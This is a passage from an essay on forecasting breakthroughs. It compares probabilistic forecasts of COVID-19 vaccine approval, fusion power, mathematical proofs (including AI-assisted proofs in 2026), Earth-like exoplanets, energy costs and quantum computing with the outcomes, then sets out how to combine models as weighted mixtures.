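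This rule is odd in two ways. C stays the same regardless of the number of results, so one failure lowers the chance as much as ten in a row. The model also applied the proportional change to every stage. A failed viral-vector trial therefore halved similar candidates' chance of passing each phase, and those with all three phases ahead became an eighth as likely to pass them all.

McDonnell and colleagues then ran a Monte Carlo simulation 30,000 times. In each run, the computer drew a length for every stage and decided at random whether each candidate passed. Phase 3 took 3 to 18 months, most likely 9, before adjustments for technology and funding. In 30% of runs, an event such as a fall in infections slowed every phase 3 trial by half. The share of runs with at least one approval gave the forecast:

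| Date | Chance of at least one approval |
|---|---|
| End of 2020 | 1.7% |
| January 2021 | 14% |
| End of April 2021 | 50% |
| End of 2021 | 85% |
| End of 2022 | 98% |

### How the forecast did

On 19 December 2020 Swissmedic (2020), the Swiss regulator, authorised Pfizer/BioNTech's RNA vaccine in what it described as the world's first authorisation under the ordinary procedure. Britain and the United States had already authorised the vaccine that month, but only for emergency use. Swissmedic is on the WHO's list, so its decision met the forecast's definition. On 21 December the European Commission (2020) granted a conditional authorisation, which would also have counted.

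The first approval came about four months before the median date, when the model had given it less than a 1.7% chance of happening by then. If trial results alone are enough, the event happened in November, when Pfizer and BioNTech reported their final results. The forecast for the end of 2021 looks much better, because the model had given the event an 85% chance and it happened.

Part of the error came from the model's assumption that regulators start their review only after phase 3 ends. The model started the review one month after the trial and allowed another one to six months for it, or slightly less for a well-funded RNA vaccine. A trial that finished in November was therefore very unlikely to lead to approval before January in the model, which probably explains the jump from 1.7% to 14%. Swissmedic actually received the application in mid-October, examined the data as they arrived,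 and approved the vaccine about a month after the final results.

The estimated success rates were also too low. The US government's Operation Warp Speed backed six vaccines. The model predicted an average of 1.4 successes by September 2023 and put the chance of three or more at 17%. The European Commission had authorised all six by the end of 2022, although the last, from Sanofi and GSK, was a version adapted to a newer variant of the virus. The experts expected the first vaccines to reduce infections by about 61%, but Swissmedic reported protection of over 90%.

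All the vaccines depended on how hard the virus was to vaccinate against, and many targeted the same protein on its surface, but the model linked candidates only if they shared a technology. Even that link was weak, as shown by the six-vaccine portfolio that McDonnell and colleagues built to minimise the risk of total failure. They started with the candidate that succeeded most often in the simulation, Sinovac's, at 35%. They then added the candidate that succeeded most often in the runs where Sinovac's had failed, and repeated the process. The portfolio had an 85.7% chance of at least one success. If the vaccines were fully independent, their individual chances of failure would imply 86.1%.

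McDonnell and colleagues tested different levels of difficulty but reported the results separately. With every success rate one standard deviation higher and every stage faster, the median date was January 2021 and an average of 18 vaccines won approval within three years. With success rates lower and stages slower by the same amounts, the median was April 2022, and almost 20% of runs had no approval within three years, compared with 0.5% in the standard scenario. Giving the standard scenario half the weight and the other two a quarter each (my own weights) raises the chance of no approval to about 5%, and would also raise the chance of many approvals. A shared obstacle has the same effect in the many-teams formula, but here the shared uncertainty turned out to favour every team.

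The Center for Global Development's *When Will We Have a COVID-19 Vaccine?* stresses the value of backing varied candidates and does not present the date as its main finding. It warns that the model treats vaccines with the same technology, funding category and stage as identical. After further vaccine news, the Center amended the model and released it as a web tool.

### Which candidates mattered

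Very few of the 235 candidates had much influence on the forecast. The 23 with substantial outside funding or a large drug company behind them accounted for nearly three-quarters of the expected approvals, while the 178 from small companies and universities accounted for about a tenth. These shares come from multiplying the number of candidates in each funding category by that category's average success rate.

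The early candidates hardly affected the date of the first approval. Raising the preclinical success rate from 20% to 100% changed the median wait by no more than a month, while the same increase in the chance of passing the regulator's review cut it from 24 months to 9. A forecaster interested in a first success should therefore spend most of their time on the few projects closest to finishing.

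An earlier forecast relied more heavily on the number of candidates. In April 2020, *COVID-19 Vaccines*, by Vladimir Shnaydman and Jack Scannell in Applied Clinical Trials, simulated 80 candidates, 75 of them preclinical. The simulation gave every candidate the same range of success rates, averaging about 10%, and treated the candidates as independent. It estimated about a 60% chance of an approval within 18 months. With 120 candidates, the chance rose to about 70%.

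The many-teams formula gives a similar answer. A 40% chance that all 80 fail implies that each has about a 1.1% chance of approval within 18 months. With 120 such candidates, the chance of at least one approval is 75%. But Shnaydman and Scannell also reported that raising each candidate's success rate from 10% to 11% would increase the chance of an approval from 60% to 80%. The formula gives only about 63%, so the simulated change was probably larger than they described.

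Both forecasts were too cautious, but the October one used far more information. It correctly ranked the Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine among the most likely to succeed, second only to Sinovac's. The model gave it a 30% chance, compared with 20% for Moderna's. Both were RNA vaccines with large outside funding, and their forecasts differed only because BioNTech had started phase 3 three months earlier.

### Why historical success rates misled

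A forecaster who wanted to avoid expert opinion could have started with the record of past vaccines. In *Probability of Success and Timelines for the Development of Vaccines*, MacPherson, Hutchinson and colleagues followed vaccines against 23 emerging viral diseases from 2005 to March 2020. They found 220 development efforts, 76 of which had gone beyond phase 1. They estimated that a vaccine entering phase 2 had a 10.0% chance of a US licence within ten years (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 16.9%). The estimate was 3.2% when they excluded pandemic influenza.

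The paper, published on 24 November 2020, concluded that licensing a non-influenza vaccine within 18 months of the pandemic's start would be unprecedented. Swissmedic authorised a COVID-19 vaccine less than four weeks later. MacPherson and colleagues had warned that their historical figures would not necessarily predict the outcome for COVID-19.

Testing many vaccines can make at least one success likely even when each has a low chance. By early October, 30 COVID-19 vaccines had reached phase 2 or 3. If each independently had a 10% chance of being licensed within ten years, the chance of at least one licence was 96%. At 3.2% each, it was 62%. The historical record was most misleading about speed. Apart from influenza vaccines, the fastest success in the study was an Ebola vaccine that took five years from the start of phase 2.

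Several things made COVID-19 different. Developers ran trial phases at the same time instead of one after another, and governments paid for factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Infections were so common that large trials could quickly show whether a vaccine protected people. Most people who caught the virus recovered and seemed to gain some immunity, which suggested that a vaccine could produce it too. HIV is much harder to vaccinate against, and none of the 60 HIV efforts among the study's 220 led to a licence.

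The end of outbreaks explains only a small part of the low success rate of vaccines. When an outbreak ends, developers can't find enough infected areas for a trial, and buyers lose interest. But when MacPherson and colleagues excluded vaccines whose trials had stopped as an outbreak ended, the success rate rose only from 10.0% to 13.5%, or from 3.2% to 5.0% when influenza vaccines are also excluded.

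Other reference classes would have given very different rates. *Risk in Vaccine Research and Development Quantified* (Pronker et al., 2013) estimated from 605 candidates that about 7% of vaccines in development reach the market. *Estimating Probabilities of Success of Vaccine and Other Anti-Infective Therapeutic Development Programs* (Lo, Siah and Wong, 2020) put the rate for industry-sponsored vaccine programmes at 39.6%. That second figure includes vaccines for well-understood diseases, and companies tend to sponsor projects that look likely to succeed. Even so, only 12 of the 27 disease categories had produced an approval, so the average combines diseases where vaccines often work with others where none had been approved.

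Pandemic influenza vaccines were the best precedent for fast approval. In 2009, two went from the start of phase 2 to a licence in a little over six weeks, because manufacturers could adapt a method they already used every year. COVID-19 developers had less to build on, so a sensible forecaster would have expected them to take between six weeks and five years. Such a wide range was little help in predicting whether approval would come in 2020 or 2022. To narrow it, the forecaster needed to know how far the leading trials had progressed.

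The speed of COVID-19 vaccine development would be an equally poor basis for forecasting ordinary vaccines. *Tracking Canada's 2015 vaccine research and development priorities* counts 45 vaccines that Canada authorised from 2020 to 2024, of which 30 were for COVID-19. The other 15 amount to 3.0 a year, compared with 3.4 a year in the 2010s and 3.1 in the 2000s. The exceptional effort sped up COVID-19 vaccines, but the authorisation rate for other vaccines did not rise.

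### Portfolios for neglected diseases and Alzheimer's

The historical rates the interviewers showed the COVID-19 experts came from the Portfolio-to-Impact model, which Terry, Yamey and colleagues published in 2018. It estimates how many new products a set of research projects should yield and how much they will cost. For each type of product, the model has a cost, duration and chance of success at every stage. Users enter the number of projects at each stage, and the model calculates the launches expected in each later year.

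With its rates for simple vaccines, about nine of 100 preclinical candidates should complete phase 3, after an average of 9.4 years. For complex vaccines, two or three of 100 should complete it, after an average of 12.7 years. If 30 complex candidates each have an independent 2.4% chance of completing phase 3, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.976³⁰, or 52%.

In a companion study, Young, Bekele and colleagues (2018) applied the model to 538 products in development for neglected diseases. They estimated that taking them all through the remaining stages would cost about $16.3 billion and lead to about 128 launches, including drugs, vaccines and diagnostic tests. They thought the pipeline was unlikely to produce a highly effective vaccine against malaria, tuberculosis or HIV. An older study, *Analysis of Neglected Tropical Disease Drug and Vaccine Development Pipelines*, used the same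 basic method to predict how many products would qualify for a US reward scheme.

Some important products have arrived since 2018, including pretomanid for drug-resistant tuberculosis and fexinidazole for sleeping sickness. The WHO also recommended malaria vaccines in 2021 and 2023. The second, R21, cut cases by about 75% in the first year among children who received it just before the malaria season. This may contradict the forecast, depending on what "highly effective" means. A few well-known products aren't enough to judge the forecast of 128 launches. Testing it would require following the same 538 products and comparing actual spending with the $16.3 billion, because the forecast assumed that funders would pay for every stage.

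In *Parallel Discovery of Alzheimer's Therapeutics* (2014), the economist Andrew Lo and colleagues asked whether running many Alzheimer's drug projects at once would make success likely enough to attract investors. They considered a fund of about $38 billion for 64 projects and concluded that the return would be too low for private investors, but that an effective drug could save US public health programmes far more than the fund would cost.

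The value of such a fund depends heavily on the success rate of each project. If 64 independent projects each have a 5% chance, the chance of at least one success is 96%. Another 2014 study, led by Lo's co-author Jeffrey Cummings, found that only one of 244 Alzheimer's compounds tested between 2002 and 2012 had won approval. At that rate of about 0.4%, the chance of at least one success among 64 projects is only 23%. The number of projects is therefore of little use for forecasting without a reliable failure rate.

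Lo and colleagues also worried that most projects targeted amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, and would fail together if that target was wrong. They therefore wanted a fund to spread its money over different biological mechanisms. After many failures, the amyloid approach produced a drug, lecanemab, which received full US approval in 2023. In its main trial it slowed patients' decline by about 27% over 18 months. The approval would have fulfilled a forecast of "a drug that slows Alzheimer's", but not yet a forecast of one that stops the disease.

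### Fusion power

In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement*, a plan for building power stations that would hold hot fusion fuel in place with magnets. It gave a different date for a demonstration power plant at each of five levels of funding:

| Level of effort | Demonstration plant |
|---|---|
| Roughly constant funding | No date |
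| Moderate growth | 2005 |
| Aggressive | 1998 |
| Accelerated | 1993 |
| Maximum effective effort | 1990 |

Congress never funded the plan's faster options. US spending on magnetic fusion rose for a few years and then fell. By the late 1980s, adjusted for inflation, it was below even the plan's lowest funding path. In 1996 Congress cut the budget by about a third, to roughly $240 million. No demonstration plant exists, which is what the plan implied would happen with funding that low.

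This outcome is weak evidence that fusion is late because governments didn't pay for it, though people often cite it as proof. The plan gave no date for its lowest funding level, so it couldn't be wrong about that level. Nobody tested its four dated forecasts, because the spending they required never happened.

The plan's dates also left out the chance that a stage would fail. In the early 1980s, experiments showed that heating the fuel more strongly made it lose energy faster, which threatened the designs for larger machines. In 1982 researchers in Germany found a way to run the machines that reduced the loss. Even with full funding, a programme could have lost years to such a problem. If reaching the demonstration plant took five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of working on schedule, the chance of meeting the final date would be about 33%. The COVID-19 forecast handled this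 better by giving every stage a chance of failure and a range of durations.

Private companies now make up much of the field. In July 2025 the Fusion Industry Association, their trade body, counted 53 companies that had raised almost $10 billion in total. Most of the companies expected fusion to deliver electricity to the grid in the 2030s. Helion had agreed to supply Microsoft from 2028, and Commonwealth Fusion Systems planned to open a commercial plant in Virginia in the early 2030s. ITER, the large international experiment in France, was not due to start using its main fuel mixture until 2039, and it will not generate electricity.

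The many-teams formula can't be applied to the 53 companies without a success rate, and nobody has one because no company has ever built a fusion power plant. Investors also reward companies for announcing early dates. US research on fusion power began in 1951, about 75 years ago, so Sevilla and Erdil's rule gives a rough initial estimate of 9/84, or 11%, for the chance of a working power plant by the end of 2035. That is probably too low now that funding has grown so much, but the companies' own dates are far more optimistic.

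Whether a fusion forecast has come true also depends on the milestone it names. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility used 2.05 megajoules of laser light to release 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. This was the first controlled fusion experiment to release more energy than the fuel target received. But the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, so a forecast of net electricity would still be unresolved.

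### When a count of projects is informative

Vaccine developers must pass the same kinds of test in roughly the same order, and they register most of their trials publicly, so an outsider can see how many candidates are one step from the end. Thousands of earlier programmes show how often each step fails and how long it takes. Fusion companies choose their own milestones, and nobody has completed the final steps. The number of fusion companies is therefore better evidence of investors' interest than of how soon a plant will work.

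AI laboratories resemble fusion companies more than vaccine developers, because they have no agreed stages between today's models and AGI and no record of failed attempts at the final step.

A forecaster could still create some of the missing structure by defining intermediate levels of coding uplift in advance and recording when each laboratory reaches them. Once laboratories have reached a few levels, the forecaster could use the records to estimate how long each step takes and how much the laboratories differ, but not whether the last step is unusually hard. To account for that uncertainty, the forecaster should run the forecast under several assumptions about the last step's difficulty and combine the results. Doing the same for the vaccine forecast would have widened it in both directions.

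## Forecasts from past rates and trends in mathematics, astronomy and technology

Nobody can say how many steps it will take to prove an open conjecture, so forecasters in mathematics have mostly relied on how long earlier conjectures stayed open. Astronomers and engineers can more often extend a measured trend. The target dates of many of their forecasts have now passed, and the results are mixed. In mathematics, AI raised the rate of proof so sharply in 2026 that the historical record was no longer useful for forecasting.

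### How long conjectures stay open

Bergal explains in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* how AI Impacts compiled the conjecture data that Davidson used. The group listed conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when each was posed and resolved, and updated the list in 2020.

The group used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method in medical studies where some patients outlive the study. Leaving out conjectures that were still open would have made proofs look quicker than they are. For each age, the method calculates what share of the conjectures still open at that age stayed open past it. Multiplying the shares up to a given age gives the chance that a conjecture is still open after that many years. A conjecture from 1970 that was still open in 2020 counts up to age 50 and then drops out.

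The resulting curve is close to an exponential with a half-life of 117 years. This means an average wait of 169 years and a constant hazard rate of ln 2 / 117, or 0.59% a year, which matches Davidson's figure of about 1/170.

Bergal warns that the sample may be biased. People may forget old conjectures that nobody solved, which would make the rate look too high. They may also remember some conjectures because they were unusually hard, which would make the rate look too low.

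### Forecasting P versus NP

The P versus NP problem is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In December 2010, Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland forecast in *New Scientist* magazine that there was a 50% chance of an answer by 2024. They based this on how long mathematicians had taken to solve 18 famous problems.

Readers objected that the sample contained only solved problems. For example, if mathematicians pose 100 conjectures and each has a 1% chance per year of being solved, they will solve about 39 within fifty years, after an average of 23 years each. Someone who studied only those 39 would greatly underestimate the average wait for all the conjectures, which is 100 years.

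Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, repeated the exercise with 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, 60 solved and 84 open. Their best estimate was a hazard rate of 1% a year, which gave a 41% chance of an answer to P versus NP by 2024.

They had little confidence in that rate because the number of mathematicians had grown so much. In their data, the number of conjectures posed each year grew by about 2% annually, roughly in line with world population. At that pace, people pose seven times as many conjectures a year now as they did a century ago. Most conjectures are therefore too young to have had a long wait, so long waits would be rare in the data even if they were common in reality. Growth may also have changed the rate itself, since far fewer people were working on each conjecture in 1900.

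Hisano and Sornette simulated catalogues of conjectures using four distributions of waiting times. They had too little data to tell which fitted best, and chose the exponential because it was the simplest. They also suspected that the list left out many conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to prove.

The 41% has a further problem. Hisano and Sornette don't show the calculation, but the formula for a constant hazard rate reproduces their answer if the clock starts in 1971, when Stephen Cook stated the problem:

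1 − exp(−0.01 × 53) = 41%.

This is the chance that a problem posed in 1971 would be solved by 2024. By 2012 P versus NP had already gone 41 years without an answer, and under a constant hazard rate those years no longer count towards the total. Only the remaining 12 years matter:

1 − exp(−0.01 × 12) = 11%.

Hisano and Sornette write that they also allowed for growth in the number of mathematicians. Even if the hazard rate had started at 1% in 2012 and grown by 2% a year, the chance would have been 13%. The AI Impacts rate gives 7%. The time-invariant version of Laplace's rule, which lowers the hazard rate as a problem ages, gives 12/53, or 23%. All three chances are far below both published figures.

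*167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) reports that the problem was still open at the end of November 2026. This outcome is only weak evidence about which forecast was best. A forecaster who gave an 11% chance of an answer by 2024 gave an 89% chance of no answer, and one who gave 50% gave a 50% chance of no answer, so the result favours the first by a factor of 1.8.

A test on many conjectures could do better. In late 2022 one forecaster listed 206 open conjectures with the year of each and used Laplace's rule to predict how many would be solved. The table compares those predictions with the averages that the two constant rates imply:

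| Years from late 2022 | Laplace's rule, 90% range | At 1% a year | At 0.59% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6–16 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 11–24 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 23–40 | 19.6 | 11.8 |

The methods' forecasts differ enough, especially those from Laplace's rule and the AI Impacts rate, that a count should show which method is more accurate. The first period ended in November 2025, but no count seems to be public yet. One would be useful because that was probably the last three-year period in which people did nearly all the proving, and a count in 2027 will mostly measure the effect of AI.

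### How AI changed the rate of proof in 2026

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. By the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*). One success in about 160 problem-years is a rate of 0.6% a year, almost the same as the rate AI Impacts found for conjectures in general. At that rate, the chance that two or more of the remaining six would be solved in a single year was about 1 in 2,000.

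Two of the problems were solved in 2026. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct.

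These were the most prominent of many results. A public catalogue of open problems solved with help from AI listed 14 by the end of 2025, 66 by the end of March 2026, 258 by mid-year and 510 by 9 August. On 6 October OpenAI released another 377 results at once, almost all from a simple prompt, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

Forecasters who knew about AI's progress were also surprised. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025), the median expert on a panel of 339 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. At a constant hazard rate, that implies a chance of about 6% in the first year. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved before the end of 2026. The mathematician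 Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

The superforecasters expected much faster progress than the historical record implied. At the AI Impacts rate, the chance of solving at least one of five remaining problems in a full year was only 3%. They were right to abandon that rate, but their forecasts were still too low.

A rate per calendar year is useful for forecasting only while effort per year stays roughly steady, and with AI it no longer does. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 working years of 2,000 hours each, in less than four days. An agent-hour isn't equivalent to an hour of a mathematician's work, but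 no earlier funder could have bought nearly this much effort on one problem so quickly.

AI also makes successes cluster, because a better model raises the chance of success on hundreds of problems at once, while one mathematician's proof of a conjecture barely changes the odds for an unrelated one. The 90% ranges for the 206 conjectures assume that whether one is solved is independent of the others, so they are now much too narrow.

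Some of the new results may be weak evidence about the hardest problems, because AI has been most successful on short, precise problems. In August 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reported that AI's greatest mathematical successes had come on the hundreds of problems Paul Erdős posed in the twentieth century. Even on these problems, one Google DeepMind agent solved only 9 of a set of 353 (under 3%) without human help, for a few hundred dollars each.

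It is also hard to say when the Riemann hypothesis would have been proved without AI. Williams reports that mathematicians are still checking a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and shared with colleagues months earlier. If his proof is correct, people would have reached the result at about the same time. The hundreds of smaller results are therefore better evidence that AI raised the rate of proof than the Riemann hypothesis is.

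A forecaster could estimate a new rate from 2026 alone. Two of the six open Millennium problems were solved between January and early December, over about 5.3 problem-years, which gives a hazard rate of 38% a year for each problem. At that rate, there is a 78% chance that at least one of the remaining four will be solved within a year. But with only two events, the 90% confidence interval for the hazard rate runs from 7% to 119% a year, so the chance for the next year could be anywhere from 24% to 99%. The January starting point was also chosen with hindsight.

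Average waiting times may be a particularly poor guide to P versus NP. Herbst reports that in November Anthropic released a proof of a problem that computer scientists had long treated as a warm-up for P versus NP. A forecast should now depend more on how much that proof helps than on the average wait for conjectures in 1900 or 2000.

Rates could later fall again if the accessible problems run out. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Tao compares the use of good open problems to mining a non-renewable resource. He also warns that mathematicians may stop sharing promising research directions, because even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. That would make it harder for outsiders to count the people working on a problem or see their progress.

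Davidson's calculation deliberately leaves out evidence about how capable AI is, so the new rate should not simply replace the old one there. A forecaster should use the earlier record for the starting estimate and count the 2026 proofs only once, when updating on AI's progress.

Even a success this clear may not resolve a forecasting question. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) asks when an AI "operating independently" will solve one and a peer-reviewed journal will publish the proof. The median forecast from 17 forecasters was December 2035. The Riemann proof doesn't qualify because Alpöge's expertise played a major part in it. The Navier–Stokes result comes closer, since the mathematicians who coordinated the agents did not contribute as subject experts, but a peer-reviewed journal would still need to publish it.

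### The first Earth-like planet

In astronomy, *A Scientometric Prediction of the Discovery of the First Potentially Habitable Planet* (Arbesman and Laughlin, 2010) used 370 known planets outside the solar system to predict when astronomers would announce one with a mass and temperature like Earth's. The definition of success caused more trouble for this forecast than the rate did.

Each planet received a habitability score from 0 to 1. The score was near 1 only if the planet's mass was close to Earth's and its estimated temperature stayed suitable for liquid water throughout its orbit. The highest-scoring planet so far, Gliese 581 d, still had a very low score because its mass was probably almost ten times Earth's.

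The forecast came from bootstrapping, or drawing new samples from the existing data to see how much the answer depends on which planets astronomers happened to find. Each run drew 370 planets at random from the list, so that some appeared several times and others not at all. For planets found by the wobble of their stars, it also drew a random orbital tilt, because that method reveals only a minimum mass. It then took the highest score for each discovery year, fitted an S-shaped curve to those scores and recorded when the curve came close to 1.

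Popular Science's *Discovery of the First Earth-Like, Habitable Exoplanet Will Be Announced* (2010) gives a 66% chance of discovering such a planet by 2013. The probability rises to 75% by 2020 but doesn't reach 95% until 2264. The median discovery date across 10,000 runs was early May 2011.

Whether it did well depends on which planet counts:

| Planet | Announced | Why it might count | Why it might not |
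|---|---|---|---|
| Gliese 581 g | September 2010 | Minimum mass about three times Earth's, in the habitable zone | Later studies found that it probably doesn't exist |
| Kepler-22b | December 2011 | In the habitable zone of a Sun-like star | Radius 2.4 times Earth's, and probably not rocky |
| Kepler-186f | April 2014 | About Earth's size, in the habitable zone | Nobody has measured its mass |
| Proxima Centauri b | August 2016 | Minimum mass about 1.3 times Earth's, in the habitable zone | True mass and size unknown |
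| TRAPPIST-1 e | February 2017 | Size and mass both similar to Earth's, in the habitable zone | Orbits a small, dim star unlike the Sun |

The paper's title specifies a mass similar to Earth's, so 2016 or 2017 is a fairer discovery date than Kepler-22b's. The forecast had given a discovery by 2016 or 2017 roughly a 70% chance, so the outcome was well within the full distribution, although the famous median date of May 2011 was more than five years too early. If Kepler-22b is accepted, the median was seven months early.

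Arbesman and Laughlin used a more exact definition than most AI forecasters do, but their score requires a planet's mass, and the Kepler space telescope measures its size. Kepler's measurements alone therefore couldn't establish whether a planet met the definition. A forecaster should check that the instruments likely to make a discovery can also measure whatever the definition requires. For AI, this would mean checking that a laboratory could run the test for the milestone.

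The shape of the distribution was less reasonable. Between the end of 2013 and 2020, the cumulative probability rose from 66% to 75%, which implies an average hazard rate of about 4% a year. From 2020 to 2264, the rate averaged only 0.7%. Telescopes improved every decade, so if anything the chance of success per year should have risen. The long tail probably came from samples in which the fitted curve was almost flat, rather than from any real obstacle.

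Other choices made the forecast fragile. Arbesman and Laughlin found that the fitted curves were extremely sensitive to their starting values, and they kept only the runs where a curve could fit the data. They still thought an error of about a month in either direction was reasonable. This is inconsistent with their own distribution, in which a quarter of the probability falls after 2020.

They also left out technological progress because they reasoned that the past trend would reflect it. When they repeated the analysis using only the 62 planets found by Kepler's method, which detects a star dimming as a planet passes in front of it, they couldn't get a date. They therefore doubted that Kepler would make the first discovery. Kepler went on to find the first Earth-sized planet in a habitable zone. A new instrument starts with few results, so a trend based on past results gives it too little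 weight.

### Energy costs

Cost forecasts avoid most disputes about definition because anyone can compare the predicted price with the actual one. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition*, compared two kinds of forecast with costs observed in 2019. In expert elicitation, researchers ask specialists for a central estimate and a range. Model-based methods extrapolate from past costs, using either time or total production, much as Farmer and Lafond did.

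The models did better overall, but both approaches underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think this is probably because government policy and market forces changed the whole energy sector. The experts' cost forecasts for 2030 were generally higher than the models' forecasts.

The errors for 2019 were mostly in one direction, so the technologies shouldn't count as separate tests. If six technologies each had an independent 10% chance of beating their predicted range, the chance of all six doing so would be one in a million. If the same policies affect all of them, that chance could be several per cent. AI forecasters have the same problem when they combine trends in spending, chips and algorithms, because one investment boom can speed up all three.

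The comparison also doesn't show that models beat experts at forecasting breakthroughs, because the energy technologies it covered were already on sale and had long cost records. A model of this kind has no cost record to extend when nobody has yet built a working version of the technology, as with commercial fusion power.

### Quantum computers

Quantum computing lies between these cases. When Sevilla and Riedel (2020) published *Forecasting Timelines of Quantum Computing*, researchers could measure existing machines, but nobody could run a long, reliable computation on them. For each machine in their dataset, Sevilla and Riedel recorded the number of physical qubits, which are the basic units of a quantum computer, and how often operations on them fail.

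Both matter because quantum computers need many unreliable physical qubits to make one reliable "logical" qubit. Sevilla and Riedel combined the measures into an index of how many logical qubits a machine could support and extended the trends exponentially. They considered their assumptions generally optimistic, so the results should be treated as early limits. They gave less than a 5% chance that a superconducting machine would demonstrate a proof-of-concept fault-tolerant computation, one that keeps working despite errors, before 2026. They also gave less than a 5% chance that a machine able to break RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, would exist before 2039.

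The first date has passed, and the result again depends on the definition. In December 2024 Google reported that Willow, a superconducting chip with 105 qubits, had stored a logical qubit 2.4 times as long as its best physical qubit lasted. Making the error-correcting code larger also reduced the error rate, as theory predicted. In 2025 Google researchers carried out basic operations on logical qubits. Someone who counts any computation on error-corrected qubits could say that the event happened, though its forecast probability was less than 5%.

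By a stricter standard it probably hadn't. Willow's logical qubit failed in about 0.14% of error-correction cycles, far too often for a long computation. Google's researchers estimated that a logical qubit with an error rate of one in a million would need 1,457 physical qubits of similar quality, about 14 times as many as Willow has. Sevilla and Riedel's index is meant to account for this requirement, so their first forecast looks sound by that measure.

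The second forecast has twelve years to run, but its threshold has already fallen. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million noisy physical qubits. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to fewer than a million by improving the algorithm and the error correction. If the number of qubits of Willow's quality in a machine doubled every year from the end of 2024, a rate invented for this example, it would reach one million in early 2038 and 20 million in mid-2042.

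Better methods therefore brought the date forward by more than four years without a change in hardware. Cotra's forecast of transformative AI had a similar weakness, because she allowed for algorithmic progress but underestimated it. A forecaster who extends a hardware trend to a threshold should also estimate how fast better methods are lowering that threshold.

### Reviews of long-range forecasts

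Establishing how accurate technology forecasts usually are requires many cases. *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) collected past forecasts from many sources, checked whether and when the predicted events had happened, and tested nine features that might explain accuracy. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones.

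Events predicted by experts were the most likely to have happened, while quantitative methods were better for predicting dates. This suggests asking experts whether a breakthrough is possible and using a model to estimate its date. But forecasters usually choose quantitative methods for technologies that already have a steady record, and those may be easier to predict by any method. Quantitative methods could have a much smaller advantage in predicting the date of a first success with no such record.

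Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters overestimated the time to an event about as often as they underestimated it. A rule such as "add ten years to every prediction" would therefore have made many forecasts worse. The forecasts in this section also erred in both directions. The predicted exoplanet date was too early, while the energy forecasts and the recent forecasts about AI in mathematics were too cautious.

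Forecasts made decades ahead can be accurate. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, assessed predictions from the 1990s about what armies would have by 2020. Expert assessors compared each prediction with published information and judged overall accuracy to be quite high. Accuracy differed significantly between technologies for gathering and processing information and those meant to have physical effects.

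A high score of this kind is hard to interpret without a baseline. If 80% of the technologies discussed in the 1990s were going to arrive by 2020, a forecaster could score 80% by predicting that all of them would. Military planners may also fund the technologies their own experts predict, which makes those predictions more likely to come true. Assessors can be generous too, since a prediction of "widespread use of robots" is easy to call correct when "widespread" has no numerical definition.

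Most of the older forecasts in such reviews named a date or claimed that something would happen. Reviewers can count how many were right, but they can't check calibration because the forecasters gave no probabilities. For example, a record of 70% correct would show good calibration if the forecasters had thought each event 70% likely, but overconfidence if they had been certain of each one.

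## Combining the estimates and correcting them over time

Using several of these methods will produce different distributions for the same breakthrough. Averaging their dates can give an answer that no method supports. If one model puts nearly all its probability on 2028 and another on 2040, the average is 2034, a year to which both models assign almost no probability.

### Weighted mixtures

It's better to average the probabilities for each date:

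F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + …

F₁(t) is one model's cumulative probability of the breakthrough by time t, and w₁ is the forecaster's probability that this model is the right one. The weights add up to 1. If one model gives a 10% chance of the breakthrough by the end of 2028 and another gives 60%, a mixture with equal weights gives 35%.

The weights should change as time passes. Suppose 2028 ends without a breakthrough, an outcome to which the slow model gave a 90% chance and the fast model 40%. Multiplying each model's 50% weight by its probability gives 0.45 and 0.20, and dividing by their total of 0.65 gives new weights of about 69% and 31%. If the slow model gives a 5% chance of a breakthrough in 2029 and the fast model 40%, the combined chance is about 16% with the new weights, compared with 22.5% with the old ones.

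The mixture can also include the possibility that the event never happens. With 10% on "never" and 45% on each model, the chance of the event by the end of 2028 falls from 35% to 31.5%. If the event hasn't happened by then, the weight on "never" rises to 15%, the weight on the slow model rises to 59%, and the weight on the fast model falls to 26%.

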